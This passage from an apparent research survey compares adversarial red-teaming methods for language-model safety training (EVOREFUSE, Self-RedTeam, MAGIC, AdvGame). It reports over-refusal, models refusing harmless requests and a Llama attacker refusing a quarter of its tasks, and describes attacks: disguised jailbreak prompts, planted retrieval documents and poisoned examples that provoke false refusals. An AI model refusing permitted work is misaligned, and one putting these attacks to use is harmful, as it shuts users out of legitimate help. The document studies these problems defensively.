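On this evidence, over-refusal depends mostly on the defender's reward and benign data, and less on what the attacker targets. Some models that never faced an attacker over-refuse, while over-refusal nearly disappears on XSTest in AdvGRPO, whose attacker looks only for harm. In the WildJailbreak experiment, adding benign examples removed most of the over-refusal, even though the researchers disguised prompts in the same way. An attacker that also tries to provoke refusals doesn't always prevent over-refusal. Self-RedTeam has such an attacker, and Llama still over-refused in the version without private reasoning.

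This judgement rests on scattered comparisons. None of these papers reports the experiment that would settle it, which is to train the same model with the same reward and benign data, once against a harm-only attacker and once against an attacker that also provokes refusals. Bullwinkel and colleagues removed three parts of their method one at a time, and XSTest compliance stayed between 95.6% and 96.9%. But every version kept the reward for helping with benign requests, so we can only infer how much that reward contributed.

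The attacker's target seems to influence which benign requests the defender refuses. In AdvGRPO, the attacker's prompts were all harmful and the benign requests were all plain, so a defender could have earned full reward by refusing anything that looked like an attack. The trained defenders did this only to a small extent. Compliance with WildJailbreak's disguised benign requests fell from 99.2% to 95.6% after training against the 7B attacker, and to 88.8% after training against the stronger 14B attacker, which also produced the more robust defender. Compliance fell much less on XSTest, whose questions are not disguised.

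A team with a good harm-only attacker can keep it and reward the defender for helping with benign requests written in the styles the attacker uses most, which for CHASE would mean fiction, games and role-play. The team will have to get those requests from another source, because a harm-only attacker gets no reward for disguising a harmless request.

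## Attacking helpfulness alone

A helpfulness-only attacker can supply harmless requests that look like attacks, which a harm-only attacker can't. Researchers have used such attackers to measure over-refusal and to write training data that reduces it. The effect of training a defender only on those requests is much less clear, because the experiments nearly always add harmful requests too.

### How EVOREFUSE searches for refusals

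*EVOREFUSE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an evolutionary search, which varies an instruction, keeps the variants that score best and repeats. Each round has five steps:

1. GPT-4o rewrites the current instruction in several ways. It can add a context that sounds dangerous, add violent or otherwise sensitive words, or make the tone extremely angry, disgusted or despairing. It also gives a reason why each rewrite is harmless.
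2. GPT-4o, now acting as the judge, reads each rewrite with its reason and discards those it considers unsafe.
3. The defender, Llama 3.1 8B, answers each remaining instruction ten times. The more clearly its replies are refusals, the higher the instruction scores.
4. GPT-4o combines parts of the four best instructions into two new ones, which go through the same check and scoring.
5. The best candidate replaces the current instruction if it scores higher, and occasionally even if it scores lower, which keeps the search from getting stuck.

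The search finally returns the highest-scoring instruction from any round. The score is:

score = average over ten replies of [log(refusal probability) + 0.03 × average log-probability per token]

A separate classifier estimates the refusal probability from the reply. The second term measures how likely the defender was to produce that wording, and its weight is so small that it mainly breaks ties. The first term adds −0.11 for a reply that is 90% likely to be a refusal and −2.30 for one that is 10% likely. A single clear answer among the ten lowers the score a lot, so the search favours instructions that the defender refuses every time.

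A tester can estimate the refusal probability directly by sampling replies and counting the refusals. The paper justifies this score by arguing that sampling can't give that estimate, because any exact reply is so improbable (around 10⁻²⁰³ in its measurements), but counting refusals doesn't require the probability of an exact reply. The score is still useful when the defender answers all ten times, because it can show which of two instructions came closer to a refusal.

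Starting from XSTest prompts, the search raised Llama's refusal rate to 33% after one round and 72% after five. Wu and colleagues then ran it on 800 prompts from TRIDENT-Core, a red-teaming dataset, and kept the 582 results that passed a final safety filter. They tried this test set on nine models:

| Model | Refused on XSTest | Refused on EVOREFUSE's test set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the search's target) | 13% | 65% |
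| Claude 3.5 | 19% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 27% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 12% |
| Average of all nine | 8% | 35% |

The search used only Llama's replies, yet Claude 3.5 refused even more often. The models seem to be sensitive to some of the same words. In one example, Llama refused to give a recipe for a "dangerous" cake that could "explode" with flavour, but complied when the cake was "bold" and could "burst" with it.

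### Training on what the search finds

For training, the researchers produced 3,000 more instructions, and GPT-4o wrote a helpful answer and a refusal for each. They fine-tuned one version of Llama 3.1 8B to imitate the helpful answers and another with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. They also trained both versions on TRIDENT-Core's safety data, so neither shows the effect of training against over-refusal alone.

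The table shows how often each version refused. Higher is better for JailbreakV, a set of harmful jailbreak prompts, and lower is better in the other two columns. PHTest contains harmless prompts from an earlier automated search.

| Training data | JailbreakV | XSTest | EVOREFUSE's test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 60% | 10% | 66% |
| Safety data | 81% | 55% | 98% |
| Safety data and PHTest | 73% | 10% | 41% |
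| Safety data and EVOREFUSE, imitation | 74% | 7% | 25% |
| Safety data and EVOREFUSE, DPO | 67% | 5% | 23% |

Training on safety data alone caused severe over-refusal, and adding harmless prompts removed most of it. On XSTest, though, the older PHTest prompts did nearly as well as EVOREFUSE's, with refusal rates of 10% and 7%, a difference of about seven of the 250 questions. EVOREFUSE has a larger lead on its own test set, but the same search produced both the training and the test prompts.

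Compared with the version trained on safety data alone, refusals of JailbreakV prompts fell by 7 percentage points with imitation and 14 with DPO. The paper's claim that safety did not suffer is true compared with the original model, which refused 60% of these prompts.

A team may not need a search to get useful prompts. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, training on 248 cue-based benign examples left less over-refusal than training on about 22,000 ordinary instructions.

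### Two repairs without a helpfulness attacker

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* only selects training data and has no attacker. The researchers took 5,000 disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, had the model answer each one 64 times, and had three judges vote on every reply. For Llama 3 8B, 2,388 prompts drew harmful replies sometimes but not always. The researchers trained the model on the half of these that drew harmful replies most often, pairing each prompt with one of the model's own safe replies.

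To repair the model, the researchers alternated these with an equal number of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. The model answered each harmless prompt four times and trained on one of the replies that wasn't a refusal. If it refused all four times, the researchers dropped the prompt. For the 8B model, this removed about 9% of the harmless prompts, including those most valuable for a helpfulness attacker to find.

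As with the 8B model, the repair recovered only part of the lost helpfulness for the smaller Llama 3.2 3B:

| Training | Attack success on WildJailbreak | Refusals of disguised harmless prompts | Refusals of plain harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| Hardest harmful prompts | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
| The same, alternating with harmless prompts | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% |

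Choosing the harmful prompts at random instead of by difficulty lowered refusals of disguised harmless prompts to 52.4%, but raised attack success to 6.8%.

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) does use an adversary, the model's own reasoning, but it writes no prompts and has no incentive to cause refusals. On a harmful prompt, the model earns reward for harmful reasoning, up to a cap, and separate reward for a safe final answer. On a harmless prompt, it earns reward for being helpful. The idea is that a model that has explored the harmful reading of a request can better judge whether that reading is right.

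Half of the training prompts were harmful and half were harmless, and a tenth of the harmless ones came from OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look unsafe. The researchers had to apply each reward only to its own part of the output. When they added the two rewards and applied the sum to the whole output, the reasoning grew more and more harmful and the model became less helpful on harmless prompts.

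The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model, SEAR, scored 0.930 on a combined measure of resistance to attacks and compliance with harmless requests. A model trained on the same data, with a reward for safe answers but none for harmful reasoning, scored 0.892. Both models had the same mix of prompts, so the comparison tests the effect of the reasoning reward, not of mixing the prompts in equal shares.

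The combined measure also favours lopsided models, because it is a quadratic mean (the square root of the average of the two squared rates). A model that refused everything would score 0.71, slightly more than one that resisted 70% of attacks and complied with 70% of harmless requests.

### Harmful compliance that the attacker can't see

A defender that answers every request never over-refuses. So if a helpfulness-only attacker's success rate falls, the defender may have learned to recognise harmless requests, or it may just have stopped refusing. Only a test with harmful requests can show which happened.

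None of these papers trains a model only against over-refusal and then measures how often it complies with harmful requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) says that optimising helpfulness alone can increase harmful compliance, but this is background to its work on refusals, not a finding.

The nearest evidence comes from *Self-Mined Hardness*, whose control runs trained models on their own replies to ordinary benign prompts. On ClearHarm, a set of plainly harmful requests, attack success against the 8B model rose from 1.1% to 6.8%, and to 8.1% with twice as much training. Against the 3B model, it rose from 8.0% to 10.6%, and to 16.6% with twice as much training.

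These runs did not target over-refusal, and the 8B model refused disguised harmless prompts more often after training. The runs still show that a model can become less safe even when its training data contains nothing harmful. On WildJailbreak, however, the attack success rate for the 3B model fell from 20.1% to 11.8% and 15.7%, so a team using only that test would have concluded that the training made the model safer.

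*Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) measures the trade-off more directly, although it has no attacker and keeps harmful prompts in the training data. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering other political questions. They tested it on 1,539 pairs of prompts, each with a harmful and a benign request on the same topic.

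Adding about 5,000 benign prompts of this kind to the training data cut refusals of the benign requests from 32.9% to 4.2%. Refusals of the harmful requests also fell, from 91.9% to 87.7%. The model wrongly refused about 443 fewer benign requests and failed to refuse about 64 more harmful ones, a ratio of roughly seven to one. An attacker that targeted only helpfulness would have reported only the drop in false refusals. If the two kinds of request are equally common, the trade-off is worthwhile as long as one missed refusal does less damage than seven false ones.

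### When "harmless" is the wrong label

Everything above assumes that the requests labelled harmless are in fact harmless. If one is harmful, the defender is right to refuse it, but the attacker still earns a reward for the refusal, and training then teaches the defender to give a harmful answer.

The hardest cases are dual-use requests, where the same information has both legitimate and harmful uses. Wu and colleagues gave their annotators a "debatable" category for these. One example is a request for ways to avoid digital detection in places with heavy surveillance, which could come from a journalist or someone hiding a crime. On average, the three annotators rated 93% of the test set safe, 5% debatable (about 29 instructions) and 2% unsafe (about 12). Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is partly subjective.

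The automated judge in EVOREFUSE is also biased towards the label "harmless". Its prompt describes the writers as highly trained and the vast majority of their instructions as harmless, and it reserves the "unsafe" label for cases where the judge is certain. The judge also receives the attacker's argument that the request is harmless. This bias helps keep alarming but innocent requests in the pool, but makes it easier for harmful ones to get through.

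The right label can depend on the product, so better annotators would not settle every case. López-Ávila and colleagues point out that a civics tutor and a public-sector assistant may need different limits on the same political topic, and they call the boundary "a normative deployment choice, not objective ground truth". To label dual-use requests consistently, a team therefore needs a written policy on who its users are and what they may ask.

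A search for refusals also concentrates labelling mistakes, because defenders refuse harmful requests more readily than harmless ones. If the judge passes 1,000 candidates as harmless but 20 are harmful, and the defender refuses 19 of those 20 and 10% of the other 980, the attacker finds 117 refusals, of which 16% are correct. If training then makes the defender refuse only 2% of the harmless ones, about half of its refusals are correct. The labels on successful attacks therefore need more checking as the defender improves. Annotators rated 2% of EVOREFUSE's test set unsafe, which suggests that the problem was small there, but Llama was still refusing a great many harmless requests.

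The defender's reward determines how much damage a wrong label does. When a harmful request is labelled benign, a reward that only penalises refusing benign-labelled requests favours a harmful answer over a refusal. Self-RedTeam's two-part reward scores the two equally if the judge labels the answer harmful, but scores the harmful answer higher if the judge doesn't.

The effect may also spread to other requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* explains that training on one prompt and response makes the same response more likely for similar prompts, roughly in proportion to their similarity. The paper uses this to explain how refusals spread to harmless requests, but compliance could spread to harmful ones in the same way. A wrong label is more dangerous here than on an ordinary question because the attacker deliberately writes requests that resemble harmful ones. A team can leave debatable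 requests out of this training, or train the defender to answer only the safe part of them.

### Denial of service through false refusals

An attacker can also shut legitimate users out of a service by provoking false refusals, and a test for harmful answers would miss this.

*LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* describes an attack in which a short, innocent-looking text added to users' prompts made Llama Guard 3, a model that screens conversations, block more than 97% of safe requests. The attacker needed access to the safeguard's parameters and a way to alter users' prompts, for example through compromised software. In another attack, 20 corrupted training examples made a ChatGPT model refuse 78% of requests.

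An attacker may need much less access if the model reads outside documents. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that look up documents before answering. For each ordinary question, the attacker plants one document that makes the question appear risky to answer. The document contains no instructions, so filters that look for prompt injection rarely catch it.

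After such filtering, the attack succeeded on 62.1% of questions on average across nine models and three sets of questions. Against GPT-5.2, the rate was between 68% and 76%, depending on the set. The attacker doesn't need access to the target model. On one set of questions, and without the filter, documents developed against Llama 3 8B succeeded 83% of the time against GPT-5.2. These figures include replies in which the model only said it couldn't answer, so not all the successes are safety refusals.

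A developer whose model reads material from strangers should therefore measure how often the model complies with benign requests while an attacker is trying to lower that rate. Training on the successful attacks is riskier. If every warning in the training data is false, the model could also learn to ignore the genuine warnings that some documents contain.

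## Attacking both with harmful and benign requests

An attacker that seeks only unsafe answers or only refusals of benign requests misses the other kind of error, while a combined objective covers both. Self-RedTeam, which Liu and colleagues introduced in June 2025, is a useful example because the paper tests several versions of it. MAGIC rewards its attacker in the same way as Self-RedTeam, and *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also counts an attack as successful if it gets an unsafe answer to a harmful seed or a refusal of a benign one.

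### One round of Self-RedTeam

A single model plays attacker and defender in turn.

1. The program draws a seed from 26,000 plain WildJailbreak requests, half harmful and half benign. One harmful seed asks for a program that deletes government files, and its benign counterpart asks for one that reads public government files.
2. The model, as attacker, reasons in private and then rewrites the seed, keeping its harmful or benign intent.
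3. The same model, as defender, sees only the rewritten request. It also reasons in private before it answers.
4. The judge, WildGuard, gives its three labels: harmful request or not, harmful answer or not, refusal or not.
5. The three labels set the defender's harm and refusal terms, and the attacker gets the negative of their sum. Each role also gains or loses reward for keeping its reasoning separate from its answer. The attacker gains or loses more depending on whether the judge's label for the rewritten request matches the seed's.
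6. Reinforcement learning updates the model's one set of weights using the results from both roles.

The attacker rewrites half of the harmful seeds and half of the benign ones, and the rest go to the defender unchanged. The defender therefore trains on equal numbers of plain harmful, disguised harmful, plain benign and disguised benign requests.

On a benign seed, the attacker gets a reward of 0 for a refusal and −2 for a helpful answer, so training favours rewrites that provoke refusals.

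### Why half of the seeds are benign

Liu and colleagues regard the benign seeds as critical because they make blanket refusal costly.

Rewriting the benign seeds also prevents a shortcut that AdvGRPO allowed, refusing anything that looks like an attack. When half of the disguised requests are harmless, a model can't tell from the style which ones are harmful. The topic is little help either, because the benign seeds imitate the form of harmful ones. A fixed set of disguised benign prompts would provide some of this benefit, but it would go out of date as the attacker found new disguises. An attacker that rewrites both kinds of seed can apply its latest disguises to harmless requests too.

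This gives the defender a reason to learn the difference between harmful and harmless requests, but the defender may not learn it. Half of the disguised requests are harmful, which is above the one-third threshold, so a defender that can't tell them apart should refuse them all.

### Results on both errors

Liu and colleagues trained five models. The last one in the table is a copy of Llama 3.1 8B that someone had already modified to remove its refusals. The first two results columns show performance on WildJailbreak's disguised requests, and the last shows performance on XSTest's plain harmless questions.

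| Model | Attack success | Compliance, disguised benign | Compliance, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6% → 53.9% | 99.2% → 96.6% | 87.2% → 89.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% → 48.9% | 99.2% → 97.9% | 94.8% → 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2% → 37.2% | 99.2% → 96.9% | 95.6% → 96.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% → 21.4% | 98.4% → 93.6% | 92.4% → 94.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusals removed | 99.1% → 24.0% | 99.2% → 80.6% | 98.8% → 92.0% |

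For Qwen2.5-14B, the attack success rate halved and over-refusal barely rose. Out of about 250 requests in each benign test, the model refused roughly six more of the disguised ones and two fewer of the plain ones. The model was still far from secure. More than a third of the disguised harmful requests worked, and X-Teaming, a method that plans an attack over several turns, succeeded on 66% of the harmful behaviours it tried, down from 76%.

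The model without refusals lost the most benign compliance, falling from 99.2% to 80.6%. Its starting score was high because it refused almost nothing, and it also answered 99.1% of the disguised harmful requests. Training taught it to refuse almost from scratch, and it learned to refuse about a fifth of the disguised benign requests as well. The 80.6% is an average over eight checkpoints (saved copies of the model), with a spread of ±7.1 points, so small differences between single runs of this model mean little.

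Two competing teams have tested Self-RedTeam again:

| Tester | Model | Attack success | Compliance, disguised benign | Compliance, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% → 48.9% | 99.2% → 97.9% | 94.8% → 96.0% |
| Wen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1% → 44.2% | 99.2% → 98.0% | 94.0% → 90.4% |
| Paulus and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% → 41.1% | 100% → 98.4% | 82.4% → 82.8% |
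| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% → 21.4% | 98.4% → 93.6% | 92.4% → 94.9% |
| Paulus and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6% → 11.5% | 98.8% → 72.8% | 84.4% → 75.6% |

The teams used different judges, which probably explains most of the differences in the starting scores. The teams measured similar changes from those scores for Qwen but not for Llama. Both teams tested the Qwen model that Liu and colleagues had released. No Llama model had been released, so Paulus and colleagues trained their own with the public code. Their version resisted more attacks and refused far more harmless requests.

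Their own method, which also rewards the attacker on both kinds of seed, had the same problem. The Llama model they trained with it answered only 69.9% of the disguised benign requests.

### Private reasoning and the Llama models

The private reasoning step had a large effect on both Llama models. These results are again for WildJailbreak's disguised requests:

| Version | Llama: attack success | Llama: benign compliance | Refusals removed: attack success | Refusals removed: benign compliance |
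|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.5% | 98.4% | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Self-play, no private reasoning | 2.4% | 52.8% | 6.2% | 47.0% |
| Self-play, private reasoning | 14.0% | 85.2% | 53.6% | 91.8% |
| Self-play, private reasoning and extra fine-tuning | 21.4% | 93.6% | 24.0% | 80.6% |

Liu and colleagues credit the reasoning with restoring Llama's compliance from 52.8% to 93.6%, but the model that scored 93.6% also had extra fine-tuning. Reasoning alone raised compliance to 85.2%. The fine-tuning raised it by 8 points more for the ordinary Llama model but lowered it by 11 for the one without refusals.

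Reasoning also let more attacks through, so some of the gain came from the defender answering more often. The reward's payoffs can be used to weigh the two changes, under the same assumptions as for the two Llama 2 copies in the WildJailbreak experiment. By this measure, reasoning raised the ordinary Llama's average score slightly, from 1.48 to 1.57 out of 2, but lowered the score of the model without refusals from 1.35 to 0.85. Only the first result suggests that reasoning helped the defender tell harmful requests from benign ones.

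The ordinary Llama without private reasoning behaved much as we would expect from the one-third threshold if a model has trouble telling whether a disguised request is harmful. It refused nearly all of the disguised harmful requests and almost half of the disguised benign ones. The problem again did not show up on XSTest, where the model answered 98.5% of the plain questions, more than the original model did.

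Qwen2.5-14B depended much less on the reasoning step, which raised its benign compliance by less than a point, to 95.5%.

Using one model as both attacker and defender may have added to Llama's difficulties. The Llama attacker refused to write the attack in 25% of 4,527 sampled attempts, while the Qwen attackers refused about 0.1% of the time or less. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the original Llama's tendency to over-refuse, which carried over into the attacker's role. When the attacker refuses this often, the defender faces fewer real attacks than the even split of seeds implies.

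### Repairing the quality of the answers

As with Qwen2.5-14B, answer quality fell during self-play for the other models with private reasoning. On AlpacaEval 2, Qwen2.5-7B's win rate fell from 33.4% to 20.7%, and Llama's fell from 24.7% to 17.7%.

To fix this, Liu and colleagues had the original model answer 30,000 prompts, half of them benign WildJailbreak requests and half from HelpSteer3, a general dataset. They then asked it to write reasoning that could have led to each answer, and removed the few examples that contained harmful text or a mistaken refusal. The model learned to imitate the remaining examples while it played the game.

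That raised the win rates to 34.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and 21.4% for Llama, but it didn't fully restore the models' ability to follow precise instructions. On IFEval, which checks requirements such as a length limit, Llama's score fell from 77.3% to 54.7% after self-play and recovered only to 69.3%. The fine-tuning also reversed some of the safety gain for the Qwen models. Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate on disguised requests was 31.8% without the fine-tuning and 48.9% with it.

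A team that copies this method should plan for the extra training and measure answer quality separately from compliance. The Qwen2.5-7B model with the poor win rate still complied with 94.0% of disguised benign requests, so a team that checked only compliance would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

### Self-play compared with fixed requests

Liu and colleagues also trained defenders on a fixed set of requests, with no attacker writing new ones. The defender's reward still counted both errors. Both versions in this table had the extra fine-tuning, and the tests use WildJailbreak's disguised requests:

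| Model | Attack success, fixed | Attack success, self-play | Benign compliance, fixed | Benign compliance, self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.5% | 53.9% | 98.5% | 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6% | 48.9% | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.5% | 37.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 21.4% | 94.1% | 93.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusals removed | 43.2% | 24.0% | 89.4% | 80.6% |

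Self-play made every model harder to attack, but every model also refused more harmless requests. The same is true of all five models without the extra fine-tuning. So even though the attacker had an incentive to provoke refusals, the defender became more cautious, usually with a modest drop in benign compliance. For Qwen2.5-14B, attack success fell by 13.3 points and benign compliance fell by 1.9 points.

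The safety advantage was also smaller on other tests. HarmBench's ready-made attacks succeeded 15.9% of the time against the fixed version of Qwen2.5-7B and 16.1% against the self-play version. For Llama, the rates were 13.7% and 14.4%.

Liu and colleagues call the fixed set "static attacks", but it seems to have consisted of the plain seeds, since their appendix describes rewriting only for the runs with an attacker. If so, the comparison is partly between training with and without disguised requests. It also shows that benign compliance can stay high without an attacker, given a reward that accounts for both errors and a supply of plain benign requests.

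Wen and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Their Qwen2.5-7B defender ended up more permissive against an attacker that kept learning during the game than against one trained beforehand and then frozen. Against the frozen attacker, the defender ended with an attack success rate of 12.7% and complied with 91.6% of disguised benign requests and 81.2% of XSTest's questions. Against the learning attacker, the figures were 19.8%, 96.8% and 94.5%.

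Paulus and colleagues tried something similar with their own method. When their attacker learned only to produce output in the right format, attacks on the resulting defender succeeded on 16.6% of WildJailbreak's harmful requests, compared with 8.5% when the attacker also learned to attack. On HarmBench, the difference was only 0.4 points. A learning attacker can clearly help, but the three papers' results differ on how it affects the balance between the two errors.

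### Helpfulness on the defender's side only

Before Self-RedTeam, some developers tried to protect helpfulness without training the attacker to provoke refusals. *DART* (Jiang, Jing and colleagues, 2024) built on MART and kept its separate reward models for safety and helpfulness.

The attacker, based on Llama 2 7B, rewrote prompts, and the defender answered each rewrite several times. The attacker then trained on rewrites that had led to unsafe answers and whose wording differed enough from its earlier training examples, without regard to helpfulness.

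As in MART, the defender trained only on answers that passed on both scores. Jiang and colleagues also wanted the hardest prompts, so they kept a prompt only if exactly one of the defender's answers passed. Training was to stop when the defender's helpfulness score fell below its starting level.

Human raters found violations in 34.3% of the original model's answers and 16% of the final model's, compared with 20% for the researchers' own version of MART. Helpfulness scores from the reward models stayed stable, but, as with MART, the tests didn't include harmless requests that look harmful.

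The result also depended heavily on the safety reward model. When Jiang and colleagues trained it on the original, noisy data, its accuracy was 55.8% and the final violation rate was 32.7%, barely better than at the start. The 16% violation rate came from using a reward model trained on data they had relabelled by hand, which had an accuracy of 65.3%. Adding a helpfulness reward would not have made up for a safety reward model as inaccurate as the first one.

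Self-play doesn't require a combined objective either. In *Purple-teaming LLMs with Adversarial Defender Training*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) started an attacker and a defender from the same base model and had them play against each other, but the attacker learned to prefer only prompts that drew unsafe answers. The defender learned to judge whether a response was safe and explain why.

### The missing controlled comparison

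We found no experiment that changes only the attacker's objective. Liu and colleagues report no run with only harmful seeds in the main text or appendices, so they support their central argument for the benign seeds by reasoning about incentives rather than by testing it directly.

The closest comparisons all include Qwen2.5-7B, which complied with 99.2% of WildJailbreak's disguised benign requests before training:

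| Comparison | Disguised benign compliance | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam: fixed requests or self-play, no extra fine-tuning | 98.5% or 94.0% | Rewriting of half the requests; the attacker's own training, which shares the defender's weights |
| MAGIC: no attacker or a learning attacker | 49.6% or 96.8% | Presence of disguised requests, and possibly of benign ones |
| MAGIC: frozen or learning attacker | 91.6% or 96.8% | Whether the attacker adapts; its reward isn't the variable |
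| AdvGRPO or Self-RedTeam | 88.8–95.6% or 94.0–97.9% | Attacker's objective, defender's reward, training method and attacker's size |

When trained without an attacker, MAGIC's defender refused more than half of the disguised benign requests, but Self-RedTeam's complied with 98.5% of them. The MAGIC result is therefore weaker evidence for attacking with both kinds of request than it would be alone. Descriptions of the MAGIC run conflict, so it is unclear whether it included benign requests. Self-RedTeam's defender also reasoned in private and was penalized for moving away from the original model, while neither was true of MAGIC's. Any of these differences could matter more than the absence of an attacker.

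Only the comparison with AdvGRPO is between a harm-only attacker and a combined one, and the ranges overlap. AdvGRPO's lower figure comes from the run against its larger attacker, and its higher figure falls between Self-RedTeam's results with and without extra fine-tuning.

The case for the combined objective therefore rests on comparisons that change several things at once, and on the argument that a defender needs training on harmless requests in the same disguises as harmful ones. That argument is plausible, and the WildJailbreak training experiment supports using disguised harmless requests, but it doesn't show that an attacker has to learn to write them.

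The experiment would be inexpensive, since a Self-RedTeam run takes about two to four hours on four H200 GPUs and the code is public. A team could keep the defender's reward and the equal mix of harmful and benign seeds, and vary only whether the attacker rewrites and earns reward for harmful seeds, benign seeds or both. In a fourth version, the attacker could work on harmful seeds while a fixed procedure disguised the benign ones. If that version matched the combined attacker, developers could get the same protection from a good dataset of disguised benign requests. Each version would need several runs, and separate weights for the attacker and defender would keep the attacker's training from changing the defender directly.

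## Should the attacker's reward mirror the defender's?

A team that counts both errors still has to decide how to score the attacker. The simplest choice is to give it the negative of the defender's reward, as Self-RedTeam and MAGIC do, which makes training a zero-sum game. The team could instead write a separate reward for the attacker, as OpenAI did for GPT-Red. Liu and colleagues support the mirrored reward with a theorem about safety. Paulus and colleagues object that this reward lets the attacker win by causing failures that teach the defender nothing useful.

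### The equilibrium theorem

Let x be the attacker's prompt, y the defender's response and r(x, y) the reward model's score, which runs from −1 to 1. An unsafe response scores −1 and a safe one scores 0 or more. The attacker tries to lower the average score and the defender tries to raise it:

min over attackers, max over defenders: average of r(x, y)

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing only its own. Liu and colleagues prove that at such an equilibrium no prompt draws a response that scores below zero. This covers every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. The proof assumes that a refusal always scores zero, because it is safe but unhelpful, and works by contradiction:

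1. Suppose that at equilibrium some prompt draws a response with a negative score.
2. The attacker could send that prompt every time and make the average score negative. Its equilibrium strategy must serve it at least as well, so the equilibrium average is negative too.
3. The defender could raise the average to zero by refusing everything. It therefore has a better strategy available, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

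The mirrored reward matters in step 2 because the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, so it is rewarded for exploiting any weakness the defender has. An attacker with a different reward might not exploit a weakness, and the defender would then have no incentive to fix it.

The proof assumes the defender gives one fixed response to each prompt. Wen and colleagues point out that if the defender samples its responses, the theorem only guarantees a non-negative average for each prompt. A defender that gave an unsafe response half the time (−1) and an excellent one the other half (+1) would still meet that guarantee.

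They prove a stronger version, in which every individual response scores at least zero. It applies to an equilibrium where the defender gives the best possible response to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. A refusal is always available and never scores below zero, so the best possible response doesn't either. The proof doesn't use the attacker's reward, so it would hold for any attacker, mirrored or not. But it assumes that the defender responds perfectly even to prompts it may never have seen in training.

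### What the theorem doesn't promise

A defender that refuses every prompt never scores below zero and can be part of an equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a helpful defender. If the attacker sends only harmful requests for which a refusal is the best response, the defender can't gain by changing its strategy. The attacker can't gain either, because every prompt would get a refusal worth zero. Liu and colleagues exclude this case by assumption, requiring that the attacker remain able to write benign prompts and that the defender not refuse them.

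The theorem also does not guarantee that the reward model is right. If the reward model misclassifies a harmful answer as safe, the equilibrium defender may give that answer. Even with perfect labels, Self-RedTeam's own reward gives a harmful reply to a benign request a score of 0 when its two terms have equal weights, so the theorem does not rule out a defender that gives such replies.

Finally, the theorem describes an endpoint that training may never reach, and Self-RedTeam's trained models were still far from secure. The usual penalty for moving away from the original model changes the endpoint as well. Under that penalty, the ideal defender gives each response a probability proportional to:

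original model's probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

Here β is the penalty's coefficient. With β at 0.1, the value Paulus and colleagues use, a response that scores one point lower than another becomes about 22,000 times less likely relative to it. Still, every response that the original model could give keeps a nonzero probability.

### How an attacker could win with gibberish

A mirrored attacker can win on both kinds of seed by getting the defender to produce gibberish, a problem Paulus and colleagues warn about. Gibberish is neither a helpful answer nor a good deflection, their term for a reply that engages with the user but steers away from what the request asks for. They argue that this makes the attacker's task too easy and that the resulting defender won't be robust.

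The instructions for their judge show how this could happen. For harmful seeds, the judge scores replies for deflection from 0 to 10, and both unreadable replies and direct answers should get 0 to 2. An attacker rewarded with the negative of this score would gain as much from eliciting nonsense as from eliciting dangerous information.

The objection is weaker against Self-RedTeam, whose judge labels only whether a reply is harmful and whether it is a refusal. A gibberish reply is neither, so on a benign seed it gives the attacker −2, the worst possible result. On a harmful seed it gives the attacker 0, compared with −2 for a refusal and +2 for a harmful answer.

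MAGIC scores replies the same way, and its defenders became robust. After training with a mirrored attacker, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell from 58.3% to 7.6% for Qwen2.5-14B and from 65.9% to 14.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. Compliance with disguised benign requests fell only from 100% to 94.4% and from 99.2% to 96.8% for the two models, respectively.

A mirrored reward can also favour a defender that produces gibberish. AdvGRPO's defender earns almost full reward for an off-topic reply to a harmful request, because such a reply has an attack score close to zero. Bullwinkel and colleagues prevent one version of this problem by giving the defender no reward if the request is in English and more than 30% of the letters in the reply are non-Latin.

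### AdvGame's swapped reward

AdvGame, the method of Paulus and colleagues, gives the attacker the reward that the defender would earn on the opposite kind of seed. The attacker therefore gains by making the defender mistake one kind of request for the other, so that it complies on a harmful seed when it should deflect, or deflects on a benign seed when it should comply.

For the defender, the judge compares two responses, y and y′, to the same rewritten request. For the attacker, it compares two rewrites, x and x′, of the same seed, along with the response to each. P(a ≻ b) is the probability that the judge prefers a to b, and the subscript shows whether the criterion is compliance or deflection.

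| Seed and rewrite | Defender: y preferred to y′ | Attacker: (x, y) preferred to (x′, y′) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, rewrites faithful | P_deflect(y ≻ y′) | P_comply(y ≻ y′) |
| Benign, rewrites faithful | P_comply(y ≻ y′) | P_deflect(y ≻ y′) |
| Either, with an unfaithful rewrite | ½ | 1 if only x is faithful, 0 if only x′ is, ½ if neither is |

A mirrored attacker would instead have 1 − P_deflect(y ≻ y′) on harmful seeds and 1 − P_comply(y ≻ y′) on benign ones. For readable replies, this would make little difference, because a reply that deflects less usually complies more. The rules differ on replies that do neither:

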